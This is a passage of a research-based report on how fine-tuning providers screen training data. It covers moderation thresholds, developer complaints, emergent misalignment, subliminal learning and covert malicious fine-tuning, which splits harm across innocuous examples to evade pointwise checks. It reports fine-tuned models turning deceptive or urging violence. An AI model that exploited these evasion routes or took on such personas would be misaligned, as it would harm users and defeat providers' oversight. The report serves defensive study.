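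OpenAI has disclosed less about how it checks text. According to its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, in 2023 it used its Moderation API, which developers can also use to score text for harm, and a moderation system powered by GPT-4. Its current main guide gives no categories or thresholds for the training text, and no limit on flagged examples.

OpenAI's rules for images, given in *Vision fine-tuning*, are clearer. The company removes images that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell humans from software) and trains on the rest.

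When OpenAI rejects a text file, it tells the customer that the file contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create outputs that violate them. A developer posted this message in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some violations. The second reason may mean that OpenAI also judges the file's overall purpose, but it doesn't explain this in the message.

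OpenAI kept its error messages about images "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse", according to a reply on its behalf to a complaint by the developer wguo6358 in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*. Precise messages help honest customers fix their files, but they also show dishonest customers where the limits are. OpenAI planned to start giving reasons for skipping images, though it still wouldn't normally identify which ones it had skipped.

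### Thresholds for a whole file

A pointwise check judges each training example or conversation alone. A dataset-level check judges many examples together, for instance by looking for a pattern that no single example contains. A count of flagged examples covers the whole file, but it can miss such a pattern because each flag comes from a pointwise check.

Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of harmful examples and 2 per cent of harmless ones. If a share $p$ of the file is harmful, the share it flags will on average be

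$$0.9\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)$$

The provider is deciding whether to reject files when more than 5 per cent of the examples are flagged, or more than 3 per cent. With these invented figures, the two thresholds work as follows:

| File | Examples flagged on average | Chance of rejection at 5 per cent | Chance of rejection at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmless examples | 20 | Almost none | About 1 per cent |
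| 50 harmless examples | 1 | 8 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 980 harmless examples and 20 harmful ones | 38 | Under 1 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 500 harmless examples and 500 harmful ones | 460 | Practically certain | Practically certain |

At a 5 per cent threshold, the check rejects the half-harmful file but nearly always passes the one with 20 harmful examples. The lower threshold catches that file too, but it also rejects a quarter of the small harmless files, because two wrongly flagged examples out of 50 are enough to reject a file. The provider could set different thresholds for different file sizes, or remove the flagged examples and train on the rest. In the third file, this would remove about 20 harmless examples and leave an average of 2 harmful ones.

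These calculations assume that the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly, but real mistakes tend to cluster by subject. If the classifier flags 2 per cent of harmless text in general but 30 per cent of harmless political argument, a political scientist's file will almost certainly fail at either threshold.

### What counts as a harmful example

A company might fine-tune a model to moderate an online forum. Each training example pairs a post with the label "keep" or "remove", and many of the posts contain threats and slurs because the model has to learn to recognise them. A classifier that scores the whole example will flag these examples, although the customer is only teaching the model to answer "remove".

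The provider could score only the answers, which would also keep examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found such examples make models safer. WildGuard, a freely available classifier, scores the request and the answer separately and also detects refusals.

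Scoring answers doesn't work as well for other kinds of fine-tuning. In preference-based training, a file meant to make a model less abusive may contain plenty of abuse among the rejected answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider has to inspect the grader as well as the file.

A programming teacher might want a model that writes programs with deliberate security flaws for students to find. The training file would probably pass Microsoft's screening, because none of its four categories covers insecure code. It should pass, but the same screening would probably also pass a file that trains a model to give flawed code, without warning, to people who asked for working software. The provider has to read the requests as well as the code to tell the two files apart.

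Even then, the apparent quality of the code may not predict the effect of training on it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B separately on secure code and on insecure code. Its rate of unsafe answers to other questions rose from 40.75 per cent to 47.85 per cent after training on the secure code, but only to 45.4 per cent after training on the insecure code.

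Medical text often contains words about harm. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, complained that Microsoft's filter blocked psychiatric notes containing phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", which clinicians have to record. A Microsoft moderator replied that the system can't inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. That filter was applied to a model in use, not to training data, but a classifier that screens training files could make the same mistake. It could similarly flag a court judgment that describes an assault as violent content.

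When the classifier handles a language badly, it may flag an ordinary word because it resembles an English slur, or pass a threat because it can't interpret the sentence. A translation project for a small language could therefore get access to fine-tuning and still have its file wrongly rejected. The provider would need someone who speaks the language to read a sample. Microsoft's and OpenAI's guides to these checks give no error rates by language.

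### Complaints about rejected files

Developers' forums give some idea of how false rejections affect developers, but not of how often they happen. People whose fine-tuning jobs run normally have little reason to post, and outsiders usually can't check the complaints because they can't see the training files.

The developer who posted OpenAI's rejection message was an academic training a model to classify political statements. OpenAI had accepted the task for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4o mini. Its support staff suggested removing the problematic posts, which would have made the results impossible to compare with the earlier model's. The researcher then tried a public benchmark of political opinions on Twitter and got the same error. In the same thread, someone who wanted to train on moderation examples said that doing so was "effectively impossible".

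Other developers changed their data, but either lost much of its value or still had it rejected. One removed the 17 examples, out of 900, that the Moderation API had flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the file. In another post in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a developer reported cutting a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.

Several complaints are about fine-tuning files that OpenAI rejected even though they had passed its public Moderation API. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer asks whether OpenAI applies a hidden threshold to the file as a whole. That is possible, but a second classifier could also explain the rejections, since OpenAI used two in 2023. OpenAI may also screen files with a different version of the moderation tool than the public one. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services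 for individuals* mentions an internal version, although for ChatGPT rather than fine-tuning.

Microsoft's customers have similar complaints. Cohen (2024) reports in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that Microsoft rejected a dataset for violence without identifying the lines, even after Cohen had cleaned it with OpenAI's tool. The dataset included film and television dialogue. Ayala (2025) reports in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* receiving 70 flags for violence on data that Ayala considered essential to a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organisation to modify the filters on its deployed models, but the permission didn't cover training data.

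Some decisions also seemed inconsistent. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a developer ran two jobs at once on the same data, formatted slightly differently, and OpenAI blocked only one. Another developer, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, reports that GPT-3.5 accepted a dataset that every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model rejected. OpenAI may have good reason to set stricter limits for stronger models, but customers have to guess whether it has. When Lin (2025) asked in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* whether the CAPTCHA threshold had changed that month, a Microsoft moderator could say only that OpenAI had probably tightened its rules.

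A customer who complains may also be wrong. The developer wguo6358 thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected almost 80 per cent of a set of industrial photographs, then realised that some of them accidentally included human faces. OpenAI's representative had offered to look up the affected images. Individual review helps a customer without publishing the limits for everyone, but it takes staff time. The academic with the political data was still waiting for a reply a month after emailing OpenAI.

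### Tracing harm to individual examples

Pan and colleagues measured how well several classifiers find a few harmful examples in a large file. They put 97 harmful conversations from the ToxicChat collection into a dataset of about 41,800. Each method ranked the examples by how harmful they seemed, and the researchers checked the top 100.

OpenAI's Moderation API had 16 harmful examples in its top 100, Meta's Llama Guard classifier had 33, and WildGuard had 46. WildGuard thus detected 47 per cent of the harmful examples. Its false positive rate was only 0.13 per cent, but over half of the examples it picked were harmless. In a second test with more explicit harm, WildGuard detected 89 per cent of the harmful examples and the Moderation API detected 29 per cent.

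The Moderation API can also flag the wrong part of a file. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that the API flagged 10.75 per cent of an ordinary public dataset but none of the harmful examples that researchers had planted in it.

Pan and colleagues' own method asks what an example would do to the model. For each example $z$, they calculate the direction in which training on it would shift the model's weights, and compare this with the direction for a set $T$ of known harmful examples. The score is proportional to

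$$\cos\big(\nabla \ell(T),\, \nabla \ell(z)\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how unlikely the model finds the desired answers and $\nabla$ gives the direction of the weight change. The cosine is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. This is a form of data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

In the ToxicChat test, the attribution method put 51 or 52 harmful examples in the top 100, depending on the model, compared with WildGuard's 46. On the more explicit data, WildGuard did slightly better. Attribution also requires some known harmful examples. To find them, the researchers had Llama Guard select fewer than 200 candidates, which people then checked.

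But attribution can find problems that don't fit a harm category. In another experiment, the researchers added 150 gender-biased pairs of biographies and occupations to 10,000 ordinary ones. Up to 67 of the 100 pairs the method ranked highest were biased. A provider would struggle to find these with a classifier for violence or self-harm.

The researchers also removed each method's top 100 examples and retrained the models. On the more explicit data, the Llama model trained without filtering gave harmful answers to 10 of 20 test requests. That fell to 1 after filtering by attribution and 3 after filtering by WildGuard. A difference of two answers is weak evidence that attribution works better, although *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar advantage in one setting. On the ToxicChat data, removing the top 100 examples by attribution eliminated about half of the harmful examples but reduced harmful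 answers only from 28 to 26 out of 30. A model trained without any of the harmful examples gave 20 harmful answers, so removing about half of them prevented much less than half of the damage.

### Predicting the effect of a whole dataset

A provider could instead try to predict how the complete file will change the model. Wang and colleagues do this using the base model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that it calculates while processing text. They run the training examples through the base model, record its activity at the end of each one, and average the results into a single list, $h$. Then they ask the base model test questions and add a multiple of $h$ to its normal activity $a$ at each stage of the calculation:

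$$\tilde a = a + \alpha h$$

If this makes the model favour pandas, they predict that training on the data will too. In the tests, they used datasets with no visible connection to the preferences they produced. A keyword search and a language model asked to judge the content both found nothing. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

| Favourite | Base model | Predicted | After training |
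|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The Reagan prediction has the right direction but badly underestimates the change, and the New York prediction is wrong altogether. The method took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training, so it is fast enough for a provider to run on many jobs. But Wang and colleagues reported the best result from a range of values for $\alpha$, and a provider would have to choose a value without knowing the outcome. They also left mixtures of ordinary and problematic examples for later work.

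Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested prediction on a larger scale, using 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given behaviour. To measure the actual change, the researchers asked the models 200 multiple-choice questions about each behaviour before and after training.

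A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading AI models that just looked at 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

The researchers' own system scored 0.80 on models and datasets that were new to it. An AI agent samples the data and writes a report on any harmful patterns. Another step rates how consistently the data encourages the behaviour in question and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the behaviour increases after fine-tuning and how often the base model already shows it.

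On a test set split evenly between increases and non-increases, the system was right 69.7 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 jobs, a check with a 70 per cent detection rate and a 30 per cent false positive rate would flag 14 of the 20 harmful jobs and 294 of the 980 harmless ones. That is far too many jobs to reject outright, but a provider could use the forecasts to decide which models to test more thoroughly after training.

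Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean a sample of UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Removing the examples their system singled out usually led to fewer bad answers on the multiple-choice questions. But in longer simulated conversations, any advantage over leaving the data alone was within the margin of error. The researchers suggest this may be because their system assesses a dataset as a whole, while filtering requires a decision about each example.

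People may not be much better at this kind of prediction. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learning researchers who read training data correctly predicted a behaviour it would cause in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a leading AI model. That model did much better than the ones Chen and colleagues tested without their special system, but the two groups used different datasets and tasks. A provider that sends doubtful files to human reviewers should therefore not expect them to foresee every side effect.

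The provider can also measure changes in the model during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that gives the model 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint and compares its internal activity with patterns associated with seven traits, including honesty and harmlessness. A provider could stop the job if the activity moved in a worrying direction. It would already have paid for part of the training, but it would be measuring the customer's actual model instead of predicting the data's possible effects.

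## Safety loss that nobody intended

Training on a file can make a model less safe even if the file passes every check and has nothing wrong with it. Data screening examines what the file contains, but that doesn't establish what the customer wants or how training will change the model. The programming teacher who trains a model on flawed code has a good reason. A clinic might upload wrong medical advice because nobody had checked its archive. A shop might upload only polite answers about deliveries and get back a model that is more likely than the base model to help with fraud. The shop's case is an example of accidental safety loss, in which fine-tuning for some other purpose weakens a model's safety training.

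### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this effect soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. They then fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers rated 5 to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from about 18 before fine-tuning.

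Training on deliberately harmful data did more damage than training on harmless data, but harmless data is the greater worry for an honest customer, who has no reason to look for a problem. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students and trusts that the original safety training still works.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) later found the same thing in newer models with far less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, they trained two open-weight models on 100 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning in both studies.

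| Model | Training data | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples from Alpaca | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
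| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples from Dolly | 6.2% | 66.9% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 examples from Alpaca | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 examples from Dolly | 7.3% | 73.6% | Guo and colleagues |

Guo and colleagues counted every answer that GPT-4o mini classified as unsafe, a lower bar than a top score for harm, and made five passes through the data instead of one. These figures therefore don't show that newer models are more fragile.

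More safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained one version of the Llama model on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000, after which neither answered any of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the first version gave unsafe answers to 85.7 per cent of the requests and the second to 59.6 per cent. A model's perfect safety score is therefore poor evidence that it will stay safe after fine-tuning.

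In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of fine-tuning that causes the damage. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each of the same two collections and tested them with 440 harmful requests. Both models complied with substantially more requests after training, although the scores varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers then kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones generated by Llama-3.2-1B. Training that model on its own answers did much less harm. The damage therefore seems to depend less on the training process than on how far the new answers differ from those the model would have generated anyway.

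In the same study, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service. The model refused more harmful requests than before, which they took as a sign that OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI may mix its own safety examples into customers' data or filter the model's answers, but outsiders can't tell whether it does either. However, when the fine-tuned model did comply with a request for hate speech, some of its answers, including a death threat, were more abusive than anything the base model had produced.

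### Bad answers in one subject, bad behaviour in others

A model that refuses less is more useful to somebody who already wants to do harm. Fine-tuning can also make a model suggest harmful things to people who never asked for them. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 ordinary requests for programming help, each paired with code with a security flaw. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make money quickly or argued for wiping out humanity.

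The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the results were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

Betley and colleagues also changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Training on this version did not produce the broad misalignment, even though the answers still contained security flaws.

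In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that flawed training data other than code can also cause misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model's advice to someone who needed money was to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones and are also harder to catch when screening data. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also made OpenAI's o3-mini misaligned.

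To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many patterns called features. They compared 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after training on wrong answers, and selected 1,000 that had become more active. They then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether this changed the model's answers. Ten had a particularly strong effect on misalignment.

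The strongest of the ten features is most active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate all sorts of characters from the text it first trains on. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice about cars, it can easily make such advice more likely by strengthening a character who would give it, which also strengthens that character's other habits.

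The feature could also serve as a warning. It became more active when only a small share of the training answers were wrong, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in tests.

### How widely the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in open-weight models. They trained 12 of these models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and compared how they completed 240 neutral sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code in both runs. Three others showed the effect in one run.

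Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested more kinds of training. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. Since some behaviours were already common in the original models, they expressed each change as a share of the possible increase:

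$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ is the rate afterwards. A behaviour that rises from 20 to 60 per cent gets a score of 0.5. The table gives the averages across the datasets, along with the change in the models' scores on tests of general ability.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | General ability (percentage points) |
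|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since a model that knows less also gives more wrong answers. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts only part of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B looks safe on average but became markedly more deceptive.

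Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's findings, because the largest model in the table has 70 billion weights and the models in their consistent cases were far bigger. A provider of very large models should be wary of reassuring results from small ones.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the details of the model and the training data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained two small models on three kinds of bad advice, mixed with ordinary chat. Only one of the six combinations produced significant misalignment, at a rate of 18 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data could determine whether a model became misaligned or recovered. A provider therefore can't assume that every file of bad advice will produce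 a malicious model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A doctor who reads the training file can spot wrong medical advice, but Cloud and colleagues showed in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026 that data can also pass on a trait that no reader could find in it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a second model, the student, on what remains. Afterwards, the student names that animal as its favourite more often.

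A teacher can pass on misalignment in the same way, but according to Nature Asia, the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports exceptions, in which researchers used normal-looking text to transfer positive feelings about subjects such as New York City and Stalin between different model families.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments with open-weight models, it was strongest at intermediate sizes of LoRA's added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared if the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. This may not reassure a provider that uses LoRA. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't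 disclose the training method.

A company can also use closely related models without realizing that this creates a risk. It might have GPT-4.1 write thousands of sample answers under a long set of instructions, delete the ones it dislikes, and fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the rest. Any tendency the instructions gave the first copy could pass to the fine-tuned copy, even if nothing in the remaining answers reveals it. Someone could also try to exploit this.

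### Forgetting, a shallow safety layer or a change of persona

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning does this damage. The simplest explanation is forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model had learned about refusing. The experiment in which Llama learned from its own answers fits this explanation, because familiar text gives training less to change. The damage from larger datasets fits it too. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the model lost much more than its refusals. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, fell from 68.6 to 28.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

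Forgetting is less convincing as an explanation for what happens after 100 examples. Qwen2.5-7B's exam score fell only from 74.3 to 69.7 per cent, while its rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent. Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harmful requests, and that fine-tuning disrupts a shallow layer of processing that turns this recognition into a refusal. They tested this by reading off, at each stage of the model's calculation, which first word it was leaning towards:

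$$m = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t$$

Here $R$ is a set of tokens that typically begin refusals, $C$ is a set that begin compliant answers, and $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$. If $m$ is positive, the model leans towards refusing. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the score for refusing still rose in the later stages, but the score for complying rose more.

Training on just 10 safety examples also brought the model's unsafe answers back to zero, which would be surprisingly few if it had to learn from scratch what to refuse. Two other results from Guo and colleagues are weaker evidence. Copying the final stage of the safe model's calculation into the damaged model restored 96.9 per cent of the difference in $m$, but that stage feeds almost directly into the choice of the first word, so copying it would carry over the refusal whatever had caused the damage. Making the model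 start its answer with "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful answers, but a sentence that begins that way naturally continues as a refusal.

Other research supports the view that safety training is shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights.

Neither forgetting nor a shallow safety layer explains emergent misalignment well. A model that had only lost its refusals would help plan a bank robbery if asked, but it would have no reason to propose one. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the same training made the normal version, so the loss of safety training can't have been the main cause.

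A change of persona explains these results better. It also fits the experiment with code for teaching, since a helpful teacher would supply flawed code on request, whereas someone who hides flaws in other people's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in models that had been behaving well. These studies identified the features by comparing models before and after harmful training, so that training might have created them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) answers this objection by extracting the persona pattern before any such training.

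As Domingues and colleagues point out, nobody can yet test these explanations properly against one another, because each rests on experiments with different models, data and training methods. But the explanations may describe different kinds of damage. A shallow safety layer best fits the loss of refusals after a little harmless training, forgetting fits the wider decline after a lot of it, and a change of persona fits the effects of wrong or malicious answers.

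### Adding safety data

A provider could try to restore refusals by adding a few safety examples to every customer's training file. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset mixed with harmful requests paired with refusals. Adding 250 of these safety examples reduced the share of answers rated most harmful from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and adding 500 reduced it to 19.7 per cent. Adding 1,000 brought no further improvement, with a share of 22.1 per cent. Even with the safety examples, the model was about four times as likely to give such answers as before fine-tuning.

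Repairing the model afterwards worked better in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Fifty safety examples were enough to undo the damage from 5,000 Alpaca examples. The repair usually had little effect on general ability, but in one case the model's score on a reading test fell by 10.6 percentage points. The two studies used different models and methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether it is better to add safety data during training or after it. A provider that tried either would also need to check that the model hadn't started refusing ordinary requests.

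Emergent misalignment is similarly easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training it on correct health advice instead cut the rate to 0.5 per cent, but left the model more likely to keep writing insecure code than the secure examples did. Repairing the model with data on the customer's own subject therefore undid more of what the customer had taught it. That is welcome if the original training was bad, but a customer who wanted flawed programs for legitimate reasons, such as a teacher, would lose them.

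Misalignment may also remain in a model that seems repaired. Domingues and colleagues cite research by Dubiński and others in which treated models passed the standard tests but became misaligned again when a conversation resembled their training data.

### Limiting what training can change

A provider can also restrict the training itself, as LoRA does to some extent. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.4 per cent of their harmful requests with LoRA and 75.4 per cent when they trained all the weights. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure had risen to 44.8 per cent. This helps explain why Fraser and colleagues, who used LoRA with more than 14,000 examples, still saw substantial damage.

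LoRA also preserved general ability. After training on 5,000 examples, Llama scored 65.3 per cent on an exam covering many subjects, against 28.0 per cent with full training. But the exam doesn't test the task the customer wanted the model to learn, so these scores don't show whether the model learned it as well with LoRA as with full training.

Some methods add a penalty to the training objective. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, apply one to attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on others. Many heads concentrate their attention on a single token, often the first. The researchers found that heads that did this more strongly for harmful answers than for refusals were associated with harmful behaviour. Their method minimises

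$$f(w) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \max(0, d_h)$$

where $f(w)$ measures how poorly the model with weights $w$ fits the customer's data, $H$ is the set of heads, and $d_h$ is how much more head $h$ concentrates its attention on harmful answers than on refusals. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to safety relative to the customer's task. The researchers report that their method lowered harmful answers by an average of 5.5 to 11.4 per cent compared with six earlier ones, with comparable accuracy on the customer's task. They designed it for files that contain some harmful examples, and the provider has to process harmful answers and refusals of its own throughout training.

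The simplest option is to train less. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and looked for the last one that was not significantly misaligned. On average, these copies had learned 93 per cent of the task. Most of them came from partway through the first pass over the data. OpenAI saves copies only at the end of each pass, so its customers couldn't have stopped there. For GPT-4o, the researchers instead made each adjustment to the weights much smaller, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

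Such a compromise is harder when the training data is itself harmful advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical answers, and all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of the performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment mostly rose as models fit their training data more closely, and that changing the learning schedule made little difference. A clinic with wrong advice in its archive would do better to correct the archive and train again than to look for a good stopping point.

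## Covert malicious fine-tuning and the limits of judging examples one at a time

In covert malicious fine-tuning, the customer wants a harmful model and has prepared the training file to get past the provider's checks. This differs from the case of a clinic that has trained a model on wrong advice by mistake, where the provider can explain the problem because the clinic will want to hear about it.

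A customer who uploads plainly harmful questions and answers has the same aim as a covert attacker but does not try to hide it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers can detect such data by combining data screening, precautions during training and tests afterwards. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe by accident, leaving it just as likely to help a criminal.

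A third party can also plant harmful examples in data that a customer then uploads in good faith, an attack called data poisoning. For instance, a translation agency might buy sample sentences from a contractor who has added some that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats this separately from what it calls fine-tuning circumvention. A poisoner controls some of the training data, while an attacker using fine-tuning circumvention can change the model itself, for example through a public fine-tuning service, and does so to remove its refusals.

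The distinction affects how much the provider should reveal when it rejects a file. But the translation agency and a dishonest customer could upload identical files, so the provider can't always tell from the data which one it is dealing with.

### The published results

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi et al., 2024) reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4 followed harmful instructions 99 per cent of the time while passing data inspection, safety tests, and filters on its inputs and outputs. Later studies up to 2026 found similar weaknesses in newer models, including some from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic.

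Attacks on fine-tuning can work better on some models than on others. When Li and colleagues tested several attacks under the same conditions, some that had succeeded on earlier models had less effect on modern open-weight ones. Another, which researchers had reported as nearly perfect in larger models, failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion weights. These attacks differed from the one on GPT-4, but the results suggest that a provider should test its own models rather than rely on a published success rate for someone else's.

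### The argument against pointwise checks

A provider might hope to solve the problem with a better classifier. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford argued that this can't be enough if the classifier judges each example or conversation alone. The argument of Davies, Winsor and colleagues, in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

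1. A pointwise check has to pass any example that is acceptable by itself.
2. Harm can lie in a combination of examples that are each acceptable.
3. Therefore, no pointwise check is sufficient.

To see why a better classifier doesn't help, let $c(x)$ be 1 if the check flags example $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the provider rejects any file with a flagged example. Now take a harmful file $D$ in which every example also appears in some honest customer's file. If the provider wants to accept all the honest files, $c(x)$ must be 0 for every example in them, so

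$$\max_{x \in D} c(x) = 0$$

and the harmful file passes too. This is true whether $c$ is a list of banned words or a panel of experts. Allowing a certain number of flags makes no difference if the harmful file draws its examples from the same range as honest files, because the check will flag about the same share of each. The argument also applies to usage monitoring that judges each conversation separately.

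Banks face a similar problem. In the United States, they must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so someone with $45,000 to hide might deposit $9,000 on each of five days. No single deposit is large enough to require a report. Splitting up transactions to avoid a report is called structuring, and it is illegal.

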